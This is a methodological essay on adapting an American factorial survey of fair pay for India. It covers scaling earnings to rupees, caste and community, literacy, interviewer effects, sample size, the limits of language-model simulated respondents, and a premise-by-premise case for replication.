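National differences in the Global Preference Survey are also small enough for response styles to matter. Differences between countries account for 7 to 13.5 per cent of the variation, depending on the trait. A typical country's average therefore differs from the world average by about 0.26 to 0.37 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. In the example of countries A and B, that gap would be 0.3 to 0.4 points on the seven-point scale, much less than the one-point difference that scale use alone produced.

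Questions that predict behaviour among German students might not do so elsewhere. Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, repeated the German test with 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. Hypothetical versions of the experiments predicted real choices best in every country, though several questions worked less well in Kenya. The self-ratings that added most to these predictions varied by country. Kosfeld and colleagues also cite a study of about 100 people from low-income Kenyan households, in which only the hypothetical choices predicted behaviour.

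For a fairness survey in India, this favours asking people to divide a specific sum rather than asking how much they value equality. But the evidence comes from questions about risk, patience and generosity, asked mostly of students, and none of these tests took place in India. Falk and colleagues interviewed 2,539 Indians in 11 languages for the main survey, but they first tried out the wording in 22 countries that included Bangladesh and not India. Each trial had only 10 to 15 people, enough to discover that the words "lottery" and "charity" caused problems but far too few to test whether the questions were equivalent across countries.

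## Adapting a fairness survey for India

Hufe and Weishaar's factorial survey is a reasonable starting point for a study in India because respondents divide a specific sum between two described workers. Researchers would need new amounts, new descriptions of work and a way to include people who have difficulty reading. Each change could make the Indian answers harder to compare with the American ones.

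### The American survey

Hufe and Weishaar surveyed 1,602 American adults online in October and November 2022. Each respondent saw five, seven or nine pairs of workers and used a slider to divide each pair's earnings between the two workers. The survey described each worker by six characteristics, such as education and weekly hours, and used a random number instead of a name. This is helpful for India, where a surname can reveal caste.

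In the test with real pay, Hufe and Weishaar told 802 of the respondents that one of the workers was real and that one randomly chosen respondent would set that worker's pay. They had hired a 26-year-old graduate who would receive $500 plus whatever the chosen respondent gave her, up to a total of $5,700. Only about 5 per cent of respondents correctly identified her afterwards, roughly the share expected from guessing.

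The prospect of real pay changed the average division by at most 1.1 percentage points in each of the five pairs that everyone judged. The margins of error rule out shifts much larger than 3 points. But each respondent had only about a 1 in 800 chance of being chosen, so many may have treated the decision as hypothetical anyway. Hufe and Weishaar leave open whether smaller sums with better odds would give the same result.

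A week later, 709 respondents judged three of the pairs again. The correlation between each person's three old answers and three new ones averaged 0.56, but this overstates how stable individual views are. Most people give more to someone who works 50 hours than to someone who works 5, so one respondent's first answers would also resemble a stranger's second answers. For a single pair, where this can't happen, the correlations were between 0.33 and 0.41. The survey is therefore better for comparing large groups than for classifying individuals.

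An Indian version of the survey would have to change the slider's starting point. The slider started at the workers' current earnings, so someone reluctant to change any division would look like a libertarian. About 9 per cent of respondents were classified as libertarian because they left nearly every pair's earnings unchanged.

The other problem is that all respondents judged the same few pairs. This made it easier to test the effect of real pay, but some of the workers' characteristics varied together. If the better-educated worker in a pair also works longer hours, for example, researchers can't easily tell which difference led respondents to give that worker a larger share. Hufe and Weishaar found that Americans rewarded education and long hours, made no detectable distinction between men and women, and gave slightly less to people with well-educated parents. They describe these results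 as suggestive. Drawing different pairs for each respondent would produce firmer estimates.

Almås, Hufe and Weishaar plan to use the method in a much larger project. *(Un)Fair inequality in the labor market*, a grant summary from the Swedish research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, gives a target of 20 countries, while a job advertisement on Jobijoba gives 50. Neither lists the countries, so it is unclear whether India is among them. In a CV dated April 2026, Hufe described data collection as "in preparation", with the main grant running until 2028.

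### A model from Haryana

Owsley, Hajimoladarvish and Laumas (2023), in *When Linda Meets Preeti*, adapted a different set of experiments for the north Indian state of Haryana. They tested for ten well-known judgment biases among 457 low-income villagers and 457 students at an elite university. The Linda in the title is a character in a famous American probability puzzle. People who read a description of her often judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible.

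Behavioural scientists based in India and Kenya first looked for anything in the American questions that might seem foreign. They worked out which features each question needed to measure the bias, and replaced only the other details. Owsley and colleagues tried the new versions on Indian field staff, asked them how they had understood the questions, and revised the wording. They repeated this with villagers and students until few people seemed confused or answered at random.

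Translators put the instructions into Hindi, and others translated them back into English to find mistakes. In the main study, participants sat in groups of 20 with tablets that showed both languages, while assistants read everything aloud.

Nine of the 11 tests showed the expected effect in the combined sample, which suggests that the adapted questions worked. But Owsley and colleagues did not run the original versions alongside them, so it is unclear how much the adaptation helped. The tests also did not cover fairness.

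The two groups differed significantly in three tests. In one, describing the same amount of money in different ways changed students' decisions about what to buy by about 23 percentage points, but villagers' by only about 3. A study of students alone would have missed this difference.

The slider's starting position and the earnings on the screen could influence Indian respondents, though it isn't clear that they would influence Americans any less. When Owsley and colleagues preselected one charity, participants were about 8 percentage points more likely to donate to it, but preselecting a number on a rating scale had no detectable effect. Showing villagers an arbitrary number beforehand raised the average price they would pay for an item by 87 per cent.

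### Rupees, schooling and working days

The American survey used five monthly earnings, from $1,100 to $11,400. Converting them at the exchange rate would make them unrealistically high for India. Indian men in regular salaried work earned an average of ₹24,217 a month in 2025, according to The Tribune's *India's rural unemployment rate falls to 2.4 pc in 2025*. At 85 rupees to the dollar, even the lowest amount in the American survey would be ₹93,500, almost four times that average.

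A better option is to keep the ratios between the amounts and choose a realistic middle value. The table uses ₹18,000, close to the average for self-employed men (₹17,914) and for women in regular jobs (₹18,353).

| American earnings | Relative to the middle value | Indian earnings |
|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | 0.27 | ₹4,800 |
| $2,700 | 0.66 | ₹12,000 |
| $4,100 | 1.00 | ₹18,000 |
| $5,900 | 1.44 | ₹26,000 |
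| $11,400 | 2.78 | ₹50,000 |

Each Indian pair then starts with almost the same inequality as its American counterpart. For the highest and lowest earners, for example, the gap in earnings divided by their combined earnings is 0.82 in both countries. But someone earning ₹50,000 may rank higher among Indian workers than someone earning $11,400 does among Americans.

Researchers could instead match ranks, using the typical earnings of each fifth of a country's workers. The pairs would then be realistic in both places, but the gaps would no longer be equally wide. If Indians left more inequality, it might be because their pairs were more unequal to begin with. Equal ratios are therefore safer for comparing countries.

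Education raises the same problem of rank. The American survey describes people as having left high school early, finished it or gone to university. The nearest Indian equivalents are leaving before class 12, passing class 12 and having a degree, but leaving early is much more common in India. Indians may also be more likely than Americans to assume that a worker left school because the family couldn't afford it, rather than because the worker gave up.

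Weekly hours describe office work better than farm work. A labourer who finds work on three days a week may have wanted six, so a short week can be due to luck. Stating days per week and hours per day in both countries would make clear how much someone works, but not why.

| Characteristic | American version | Indian version | What becomes harder to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male or female | Unchanged | Respondents may imagine different jobs for women |
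| Age | 26 to 40, or 50 to 59 | Unchanged | Very little |
| Education | Left high school, finished it, or went to university | Left before class 12, passed class 12, or has a degree | The same schooling ranks higher in India |
| Parents' education | The same three levels | The same three Indian levels | Parents with little schooling are more common in India and may suggest a lower caste |
| Working time | 2 to 59 hours a week | The same hours, stated as days per week and hours per day | A short week may look like a choice in one country and bad luck in the other |
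| Earnings | $1,100 to $11,400 a month | ₹4,800 to ₹50,000 a month | The same ratio can mean a different rank |

Informal work is harder to fit into the survey. Vision IAS's *Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS) Annual Report, 2025* (2026), a summary of a government survey, reports that 56.2 per cent of Indian workers are self-employed and 23.6 per cent have regular salaried work, which leaves about 20 per cent in casual labour. If every worker in the vignettes has a salaried job, the survey describes a situation most Indian workers aren't in.

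Adding type of work as a seventh characteristic with three values would triple the number of possible people to 2,160. This isn't a serious statistical problem, because each respondent judges only a few pairs. But respondents would have to weigh 14 facts about each pair instead of 12, and including self-employed people would be a problem because nobody sets their salaries.

A practical solution is to use two sets of pairs. Respondents in both countries would first judge pairs of salaried employees described by the original six characteristics. Indian respondents would then judge a few more pairs that include casual and self-employed workers. Some of these pairs could describe a labourer who wanted more days of work but couldn't find them. Researchers would compare countries using only the first set.

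### Caste, religion and who set the pay

Indian respondents may think about caste even when a vignette doesn't mention it. If they take a worker with uneducated parents to be Dalit, their answers will mix a view about family background with a view about caste. More generally, Hufe and Weishaar note that their estimates include anything respondents associate with a stated characteristic.

Before choosing what to add to the survey, researchers could ask Indians what they would want to know about two people when dividing their earnings. Hufe and Weishaar asked Americans this question, and five of the six characteristics in the survey were each chosen by at least 10 per cent. Indians might ask about children, debts or land, which all affect how much money a person needs.

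Choosing at random which caste to name would separate the effect of caste from that of parents' education. But researchers shouldn't vary caste and religion independently, because the law limits Scheduled Caste status to Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists. A single characteristic called "community" would avoid impossible combinations. It could have four values: upper-caste Hindu, Hindu from an Other Backward Class, Hindu from a Scheduled Caste, and Muslim. Comparing the first three would show the effect of caste among Hindus. The list leaves out Christians, Sikhs and Adivasis.

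Respondents may hide their prejudice or their support for helping a disadvantaged group. The factorial design makes this less likely, because a respondent who gives a Dalit worker less can cite shorter hours or less schooling as the reason.

These results would have no direct American counterpart. Race and caste have different histories and legal remedies, so comparing the two estimates would tell readers little about which country is fairer. The pairs that mention community should come after the shared ones so that they can't influence the answers used to compare countries.

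In both countries, the survey can vary whether a person or an algorithm set the pay. Half of the respondents would read that a manager set both workers' earnings, and the other half that a computer program did. "Computer program" is a better term than "AI" because fewer than half of Indian adults told Pew that they had heard even a little about AI.

The description also has to specify what the manager or program considered. Otherwise, an Indian respondent may assume that a manager favours his own caste and a program doesn't, while an American may imagine a program that makes crude mistakes. Their answers would then differ because of their beliefs about managers and software. Researchers could tell respondents in both versions that the decision was based on education, experience and hours, then ask at the end whether they thought caste, religion or race had played a part anyway.

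The slider records only how people think the money should finally be divided. Someone might accept the amounts but object that a program decided them, so the survey also needs a yes-or-no question about whether the way pay was set was fair. Adding these items means repeating the survey in the United States, because the people who answered in 2022 did not know who had set the earnings.

### Languages, literacy and interviewers

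Owsley and colleagues worked in a small part of one state, where everyone could use Hindi or English. Even there, 29 per cent of the villagers spoke Haryanvi at home. A national survey would need far more languages; Falk and colleagues used 11 in India for the Global Preference Survey.

Back-translation catches obvious errors but can miss differences in meaning. In Hindi, *uchit* means proper or appropriate, while *nyaysangat* is closer to just. A translator might turn both back into "fair", although a wage could be appropriate for a job without being just. Interviewing a few dozen people about how they understood the question would be a better test. Translators into Tamil or Bengali also need a note explaining which meaning the researchers intend, since "fair" can mean either.

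Many people in India would be unable to complete the American version without changes. It shows 12 facts in a table, and 28 per cent of American respondents failed the training question on their first attempt. Owsley and colleagues used tablets successfully with villagers, but they admitted only those with at least eight years of schooling, so their result doesn't prove that tablets would work for everyone.

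Respondents who have difficulty reading could listen to a recording while the screen showed pictures of a clock, a school and two piles of banknotes. As they moved the slider, the piles would grow and shrink and the recording would give the new amounts. Some American respondents should use this version too, so that researchers can tell whether a difference between the countries came from the pictures.

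The interviewer's identity may matter as much as the wording. A Dalit labourer might not want to tell an upper-caste interviewer that a Dalit deserves more. A woman might answer differently if the interviewer is a man or if her father-in-law is listening. Interviewers influenced answers in some of the personality surveys that Laajaj and colleagues analysed, and questions about caste are more sensitive than questions about personality.

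Matching everyone with an interviewer of the same caste would be impractical, and people might also try to please someone from their own community. Researchers could send women to interview women, otherwise assign interviewers at random, and record each interviewer's caste and religion to check whether answers vary with them. For the pairs that mention community, respondents could wear headphones and move the slider themselves while the interviewer looked away.

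Each interviewer should also use both versions of the survey, one about a manager and one about a program, so that an interviewer who draws more egalitarian answers from everyone has little effect on the difference between the two versions' results.

### Online panels, household visits and payment

In *Recruiting large online samples in the United States and India*, Boas, Christenson and Glick (2018) compared three ways of finding respondents online in 2015. The table gives the cost per completed survey.

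| Source | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | $1.38 | $0.43 |
| Facebook advertisements | $2.55 | $1.43 |
| Qualtrics panel | $4.67 | $5.87 |

In India, all three produced samples that were disproportionately young, wealthy, male, highly educated and upper-caste. Facebook users came from across the country, while Mechanical Turk workers came mainly from Kerala and Tamil Nadu. The survey was in English, which must have excluded many people. More Indians are online now, so an online panel in several languages could be more representative, but it would still miss people who never use the internet.

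Boas and colleagues also repeated several experiments that other researchers had run on nationally representative samples. The average effects were always statistically significant and in the right direction, but their size often differed quite a lot from the original. So an online sample might show whether Indians react to an algorithm, but comparing the strength of their reaction with that of Americans requires a more accurate sample.

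Household interviews are slower and more expensive, but they can include people without a phone. Interviewers would visit randomly chosen villages and urban neighbourhoods, pick households at random, and pick one adult in each. Interviewing whoever opens the door would over-represent people who stay at home, and asking for the head of the household would mostly select men. Owsley and colleagues recruited in schools and other public places with the help of village leaders, and 68 per cent of the villagers in their sample were women.

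Payment affects who takes part. Owsley and colleagues gave each participant ₹400 in 2019. That was probably at least a day's pay for many villagers, since even in 2025 casual labour paid men about ₹455 a day and women ₹315, according to The Tribune. Hufe and Weishaar's respondents got at most $1.50. A large payment may attract people who need the money and make them eager to please the interviewer, while a very small one may attract only people with time to spare.

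Boas and colleagues offered Facebook users a place in a raffle, with rewards scaled to each country. Americans had a 1 in 500 chance of winning a $499 tablet, an expected value of $1.00, and Indians had a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a $309 tablet, an expected value of $0.31. For a half-hour interview at home, a fixed ₹100 would be simpler. It is more than three times what a man in casual work earns in half an hour, assuming an eight-hour day, but far less than a day's wage.

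The test with real pay would be worth repeating in India, where it would also be cheaper. If researchers hired 20 workers and let 20 randomly chosen respondents divide up to ₹30,000 each, the test would cost at most ₹600,000, or about $7,000 at 85 rupees to the dollar. With 1,000 respondents, each would have a 1 in 50 chance of deciding someone's pay, compared with about 1 in 800 in the American test. The researchers would have to guarantee every worker the legal minimum wage, which would limit how little a respondent could give.

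*Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* (Peng, Naecker and colleagues, 2020) proposed a different test. The Google researchers planned to pay 1,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk to transcribe handwriting, then have them vote on how to divide a bonus. Only some would be told that their votes could count. The researchers hoped to extend the experiment to India. Participants would be voting on their own pay, so the results would reflect self-interest as well as views of fairness. An Indian sample from Mechanical Turk might also again come mostly from two states.

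### How many people to ask

Suppose the main measure is the share of people who take money from the higher earner and give it to the lower earner. In each country, *n* people judge pay set by a manager and another *n* judge pay set by a program. The effect of the program is the difference in this share between the two groups. Researchers want to know whether this effect differs between the two countries.

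If a share is close to one half, its variance is 0.25/*n*. Comparing the two countries' effects involves four independent shares, so the variances add up to 4 × 0.25/*n*, or 1/*n*. The standard error, which measures the typical size of a chance error, is the square root of this:

standard error = 1/√*n*

A survey has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level if the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). With 1,000 people per version, this is 2.8/√1000, or 8.9 percentage points.

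| People per version in each country | Total in both countries | Smallest detectable difference between the effects |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,000 | 12.5 points |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 8.9 points |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 6.3 points |
| 3,136 | 12,544 | 5.0 points |

For example, learning that a program set the pay might raise the share of people who reduce the gap by 10 percentage points in the United States but only 3 in India. A study of 4,000 people would have only about a 60 per cent chance of detecting this 7-point difference. It would almost certainly detect a difference as large as the one in the $6 experiment, where luck and merit changed the average score by about 0.3 less in India than worldwide, but there is no particular reason to expect the effect of an algorithm to differ that much.

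Asking each person about several pairs lets the survey detect smaller differences. If a person's answers to any two pairs have a correlation of 0.3, averaging five answers reduces the variance to (1 + 4 × 0.3)/5, or 0.44 of its original size, and the smallest detectable difference falls from 8.9 to 5.9 points. The gain is smaller if the correlation is higher.

Giving everyone in a group the same version makes the estimates less precise. Owsley and colleagues did this in their sessions of 20. If people in a session resemble one another even slightly, with a correlation of 0.05, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. A sample of 1,000 would then be about as informative as 513 people assigned individually.

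Owsley and colleagues estimated that the smallest effect they could detect was about 0.2 standard deviations within each sample and 0.41 for a difference between villagers and students. Dividing 457 people between two versions gives about 0.26 within a sample and 0.37 for the difference, even before accounting for the precision lost by grouping people into sessions. Their figure for a single sample therefore looks too low, and some of the tests that found no difference between villagers and students may have missed a moderate one.

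The study could also miss differences between groups within India. If Dalits make up a sixth of 2,000 Indian respondents, the study could detect a difference in the program's effect between Dalits and everyone else only if it were at least about 17 points. Interviewing equal numbers from each group would lower this threshold to 12.5 points, and researchers could then weight the answers to match each group's share of the population.

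### A defensible study

The design below would cost more than an online poll, but it could distinguish a difference in fairness preferences from several of the most likely errors.

| Part of the study | Choice |
|---|---|
| Main question | Do people divide two workers' earnings differently when a program set them instead of a manager, and does this effect differ between India and the United States? |
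| Sample | 2,000 adults in each country, half for each version |
| Recruitment in India | One random adult in each of 20 households, in 100 randomly chosen villages and urban neighbourhoods across several states, with extra Dalit respondents |
| Recruitment in the United States | A nationally representative online panel, plus a few hundred household interviews to test whether the method changes the answers |
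| Shared pairs | Five random pairs of salaried employees with unequal earnings, described by the original six characteristics |
| Extra pairs in India | Three that also vary community and type of work, always after the shared pairs |
| Slider | Starts at current earnings for a random half of respondents, and has no starting position for the rest |
| Main measure | Share of the five shared pairs in which a respondent gives the higher earner less than that person currently earns |
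| Preparation | Local review, back-translation, interviews about what people understood, and a pilot in every language |
| Checks in India | Real pay at stake for a random half of respondents, and three repeated pairs a week later for about 400 people |
| Analysis | Main comparison registered in advance and reported with its margin of error, so that readers don't mistake an undetected difference for agreement |

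## The argument for replication in India, premise by premise

The study outlined above would be expensive, so it needs a good justification. The case for it has four premises:

1. Indians may judge fairness differently from people in the countries where researchers developed the questions.
2. Existing Indian data do not settle how people judge the division of jobs and pay by algorithms.
3. An adapted survey can produce a valid comparison with another country.
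4. The answer would be useful to people who design or regulate such algorithms.

If all four premises are true, the study is worth doing, although a study in another country might still be a better use of the money.

### What counts as a replication

Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked Americans how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants. In one version, the first applicant had a repayment rate of 70 per cent and the second 40 per cent. Respondents rated three decisions: give everything to the first applicant, give each $25,000, or divide the money in proportion to repayment rates (about $31,800 and $18,200). They rated the proportional split the fairest.

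A *close replication* repeats a study with as few changes as possible. Starke and colleagues report that Kasinidou and colleagues reused these loan scenarios and that respondents again preferred the proportional split. In India, a close replication would only translate the text and convert the dollars to rupees. But some Indian women repay loans in a male relative's name, so an Indian respondent may learn less about the applicant from a repayment rate.

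An *adapted replication* keeps the comparison between the three rules and changes the details. For example, the applicants might be two shopkeepers who want smaller loans and have always borrowed in their own names. The Haryana experiments on judgment biases were adapted replications.

A new design would start by asking Indian borrowers what a lender should consider. They might mention a failed harvest or a daughter's wedding, which the American scenario leaves out.

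| Kind of study | Question it answers | What a different result in India could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Close replication | Do Indians respond to the same materials as Americans did? | Their views differ, or the materials mean something else to them |
| Adapted replication | Does the same change in the facts have the same effect on Indians' judgments? | Their views differ, or the adaptation changed more than the researchers intended |
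| New design | What do Indians consider when they judge fairness? | Nothing yet, because no other country has answered the same questions |

The third premise concerns an adapted replication. Also giving a few hundred Indians a version close to the original survey would help show whether the adaptation had changed the answers.

### Premise 1: Indian judgments may differ

Participants in India distinguished less between luck and merit than those in any of the other 59 countries in the $6 experiment. Pew Research Center's *How Indians View Gender Roles in Families and Society* (2022) also found that 80 per cent of Indian adults agreed that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, and 56 per cent agreed completely. Only one of 61 countries had a higher share of complete agreement, according to Pew Research Center's *Key findings on Indian attitudes toward gender roles*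 (2022). Pew's interviewers spoke to 29,999 people face to face in 17 languages, so an unrepresentative sample of English-speaking graduates can't explain the result.

A critic could reply that India is too varied for one national figure. Nationally, 56 per cent agreed completely, but the share was 28 per cent in Kerala and 90 per cent in Himachal Pradesh. The national gap between men and women was only 5 percentage points.

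Part of the gap between the two states may come from how readily people choose the strongest answer. In Himachal Pradesh, 92 per cent also said it was *very important* for women to have the same rights as men, compared with 72 per cent in Kerala. People in Himachal Pradesh chose the strongest answer more often on both questions, even though that answer favours men on one and equality on the other. But they were also more likely to say that men make better political leaders (54 per cent, against 31 per cent in Kerala). That question did not offer degrees of agreement, so some of the difference in attitudes is probably real.

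This variation is a reason to study Indian views more closely and doesn't count against the premise. Other countries vary internally too, as the answers about fair pay showed. A national average also has some use, for instance to a company that applies one rule everywhere in India, but the company couldn't learn from it where people would object most.

The study outlined above couldn't provide reliable figures for each state. If its 2,000 Indian respondents were spread evenly over 20 states, each state would have 50 people per version, and the margin of error on the program's effect in each state would be about 20 percentage points. Researchers could instead interview 1,000 people in each of two contrasting states. By the earlier formula, they could then detect a 12.5-point difference in the program's effect between the two states, but they would have no national figure.

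The first premise stands. It claims only that Indian judgments *may* differ, and there are already large differences on related questions.

### Premise 2: existing data do not settle the matter

Of the studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed, one took place only in China and one only in South Korea. The review includes the work on India by Sambasivan and colleagues, who interviewed experts rather than the public. Neither the later polls about AI nor the survey of law and technology students asked Indians to divide jobs or pay.

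The existing Indian studies of bonuses and wages can't show whether people care if a manager or a program makes the division, because a person always makes the decision in them. Those studies would be enough if people cared only about who gets what, since they should then judge a division the same way whoever or whatever made it. But American job seekers cared a great deal about whether a person or a program decides. Indians might care less, and researchers need new data to find out.

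### Could a language model answer instead?

A cheaper alternative is to ask a language model how Indians would answer. Researchers can have the model simulate many individual respondents, or ask it to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each option.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures the accuracy of such estimates by the number of real people they could replace. Let *V* be the variance of a single person's answer and *G* the model's mean squared error, each averaged over many questions. A random sample of *r* people has an expected squared error of *V*/*r*, so the model is as accurate as a sample of *V*/*G* people. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, for example, *V* is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48. If *G* is 0.024, the model is as accurate as a sample of 20 people.

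On 961 questions from older surveys, the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5.2, predicted the results as accurately as a random sample of 23 people would. Its accuracy matched a sample of only 17 people on surveys from Africa and Latin America, and 13 on a set of questions from many countries. Bang and colleagues give no separate figure for India. A random sample of 17 people has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points on an evenly split question, so a model this accurate could easily miss a 9-point difference between two countries.

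Using several models would hardly help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. All 16 together were as informative as a survey of 25 people. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93 per cent of the time, so agreement between models isn't good evidence that they are right.

On 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely cited American survey, the best model was as informative as a sample of 345 people. Its training data may have included the published answers. There would be no published answers to a new question about how Indians judge pay set by a program.

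An international comparison also depends on the differences between countries, which Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*. They had four small, openly available models answer six World Values Survey questions as people from six countries, including India. When the prompt said only where the respondent was born and lived, the countries' answers differed 1.8 to 4.6 times as much as real people's did. When the prompt gave each respondent a detailed personality and background, the differences were 14 to 28 per cent of their real size. Chae and colleagues drew those details from the same list for every country, which may explain some of the shrinkage. A larger model might do better, but a researcher without real Indian answers couldn't tell which prompt's results to trust.

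Naming the country can also distort a model's average answers. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) found that it moved them only part of the way from Western values towards those of the country named. The differences between countries can still be exaggerated, because when nearly all the simulated people in a country give the same answer, two countries can look very different even if their averages are too close together.

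Abels and colleagues got better results when they described each simulated person by the values a real respondent had expressed. This method requires a real survey of the population first, and India was not among the ten countries they tested.

The people whom models are most likely to misrepresent matter a great deal in India. According to *Synthetic social data* (2025), the text used to train models may under-represent rural people and those on low incomes. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared several models' answers with public opinion in India and other parts of Asia. The models generally matched opinion on broad social issues but misrepresented religious views, especially those of minorities. Prompting in local languages reduced the problem but did not remove it.

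Some evidence supports simulation. *Beyond WEIRD* (2025) compared people in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates with participants simulated by GPT-4, an older model. On average, the simulated answers were reasonably close to the real ones in all three countries, including on women's participation in the labour force, though they tended to match less closely outside the United States. Models may also be better at predicting the effect of a change than the exact share of people who agree with something. Bang and colleagues cite research in which models predicted the average effects of social science experiments. To test this for India, researchers could have a model predict the results of the proposed study before anyone sees the data.

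A model could be more useful once a real survey exists. In American polls, the best model's estimates for groups such as women or younger voters were as accurate as a survey of 27 people from the group. When the model was given the real result for the whole population, its estimates were as accurate as a survey of 163. The same method might improve estimates for small Indian groups, but researchers would have to check it against real answers from those groups. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) warns that simulated answers can distort minority views and must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions.

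The second premise also holds, and it is better supported than the others. No existing survey answers the question, and simulated respondents are not yet accurate enough to replace real ones.

### Premise 3: an adapted survey can give a valid comparison

Random assignment lets researchers compare the effect of a change even when two countries' averages aren't comparable. In the proposed study, the change is learning that a program rather than a manager set the pay. The experiments in Haryana also suggest that carefully adapted questions can work in India.

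But the survey could still cover the wrong things. Hufe and Weishaar chose their six characteristics for Americans, and computer scientists developed the fairness metrics used in other surveys. Indians may think first about how many people a worker supports, or whether the employer pays the going rate. The results would then be precise but miss what matters most to Indians. A critic could therefore argue that researchers should first build a survey from Indian concepts.

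This objection is stronger because there is no well-tested original to adapt. Starke and colleagues found that quantitative studies of algorithmic fairness mostly relied on a single question or on scales designed for human decisions, and that none had a validated scale covering the different aspects of fairness. Researchers in India would be adapting questions that may not work well in the United States either.

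The critic is right about the order of work, and some early interviews could reveal a missing consideration in time to add it to the survey. If most interviewees asked how many children each worker had, the survey should give that information in both countries.

A survey built only from Indian concepts couldn't show whether Indians are unusual unless researchers also put the same questions to Americans. Americans might find a village going rate as unfamiliar as a labourer in Odisha finds an annual performance review. The comparison would be worth making because researchers usually take questions from rich countries to poorer ones, and reversing the direction could reveal concerns that American surveys have missed.

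Concepts of fairness also vary within India. A software engineer in Bengaluru may think about how to set a bonus more like an engineer in Seattle than like an Indian farm labourer. The early interviews should therefore include people in different kinds of work. Otherwise, the survey could replace American academics' categories with those of Indian academics.

The third premise holds only if read narrowly. An adapted survey can show whether learning that a program set the pay changes people's judgments about the same kinds of workers by a similar amount in both countries. It can't show that people in one country care more about fairness, and even the narrower comparison would fail if pilot interviews showed that Indians and Americans imagined quite different programs.

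### Premise 4: the answer would be useful

People who think an algorithm is unfair may act on that belief. In the research that Starke and colleagues reviewed, students who considered an admissions algorithm unfair were more willing to protest against it. Job applicants who felt that AI had treated them unfairly were less attracted to the employer and more likely to consider suing. These studies measured intentions, but a company would still want to know which rules its workers are likely to resent.

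Opinion in one country may also be a poor guide for another. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) studied only people in Western countries and calls for replication elsewhere so that policy-makers don't adopt policies ill-suited to their populations.

Surveys can also reveal considerations that designers left out. Saxena and colleagues asked another 1,800 Americans to judge the loan decisions after telling them each applicant's race. When one applicant had a much higher repayment rate, respondents considered it fairer to give that applicant all the money than to split it equally, but only if that applicant was Black. None of the three definitions of fairness in the study takes race into account.

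But the public may endorse discrimination. If a delivery company followed the majority in the Pew survey, it would give men the first claim on orders when work was scarce. Asking only women wouldn't solve the problem, since 77 per cent of them agreed that men should come first.

Those answers may overstate support for discrimination. Some people tend to agree with any statement, and others may have assumed that each household has one wage, earned by the husband. But 54 per cent of Indians said that men and women should share responsibility for earning money, so at least 34 per cent (80 + 54 − 100) must hold that view and still think men should come first for scarce jobs.

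The debate about self-driving cars shows how easily researchers can move from what people prefer to what a machine should do. The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used answers from 1.3 million people to build a model of society's preferences. When a new dilemma arose, the system would combine those preferences to choose an option, much as an election does.

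*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises this step. The Moral Machine was supposed to be purely descriptive, but three of its researchers also helped to propose the voting system. Even if a car follows majority opinion, someone still has to argue that the majority is right. *What should AI see?* (2022) adds that merely letting a machine distinguish between, say, athletes and homeless people could violate basic rights.

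Saxena and colleagues avoid this mistake. They say they neither assume nor show that their respondents' views are desirable, and that opinion polls alone should not settle which definition of fairness is appropriate. They see the results as one contribution to a discussion between technologists and ethicists.

The law and basic rights should therefore rule out some options before anyone consults the public. Karnataka's law already requires companies to take steps against discrimination by gender, caste and religion, so no poll could justify giving men priority there. The law still leaves a delivery company many choices, such as sending each order to the nearest courier, giving everyone a similar number of orders per hour, or favouring the fastest couriers. Public opinion is a reasonable guide to choosing between these rules, provided someone also checks how each one affects disadvantaged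 groups, including women who, like Farida, don't work late.

Majorities can also contradict themselves. In the Pew survey, 80 per cent of Indians said it was very important for women to have the same rights as men, so at least 60 per cent held this view and also thought men had more right to scarce jobs. A regulator can't follow both opinions, but it is useful to know that people hold both. An official who defends equal access to work can appeal to a principle that most people already accept, though this might not persuade them. Lima and colleagues found that Americans across the political spectrum disliked hiring software that favoured privileged groups, but the study didn't name the groups. Indians might reject favouritism in general and still accept it when the vignette mentions men and women.

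*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) cites the view that designers have a moral reason to consult the people a system will affect. For a delivery app, those are mainly couriers, and a national sample would include very few of them. A company choosing a rule for dividing orders should therefore survey its couriers too, and give their answers more weight than those of people who have only ordered meals.

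The fourth premise is true if "useful" means that the answers help designers foresee objections and choose between acceptable rules, but not if it means that a majority can make a rule fair.

### Why India and not somewhere else?

Someone could accept all four premises and still prefer to spend the money in Kenya, Peru or Bangladesh, where researchers have also asked few people about algorithms and pay. The survey would be cheaper and simpler to run in a smaller country with fewer languages.

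India has practical advantages for replication. More than a sixth of the world's people live there, and Rajasthan and Karnataka have already passed laws on platform work. Large Indian surveys on luck, pay and gender can also help researchers tell whether an unusual answer reflects views about algorithms or about inequality in general.

Comparing only India and the United States would leave the cause of any difference unclear, though, because the two countries differ in income, religion, law and much else. Adding Bangladesh would help, because its people speak the same language as people in the Indian state of West Bengal, and one translation could serve both with small changes. If West Bengalis answered like other Indians and unlike Bangladeshis, language would be unlikely to explain the difference between India and Bangladesh. If they answered like Bangladeshis instead, researchers would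 have reason to doubt that India's national laws and politics explain its people's views. A study with 1,000 people in West Bengal and 1,000 in Bangladesh could therefore teach researchers more about causes than 2,000 extra interviews across India.
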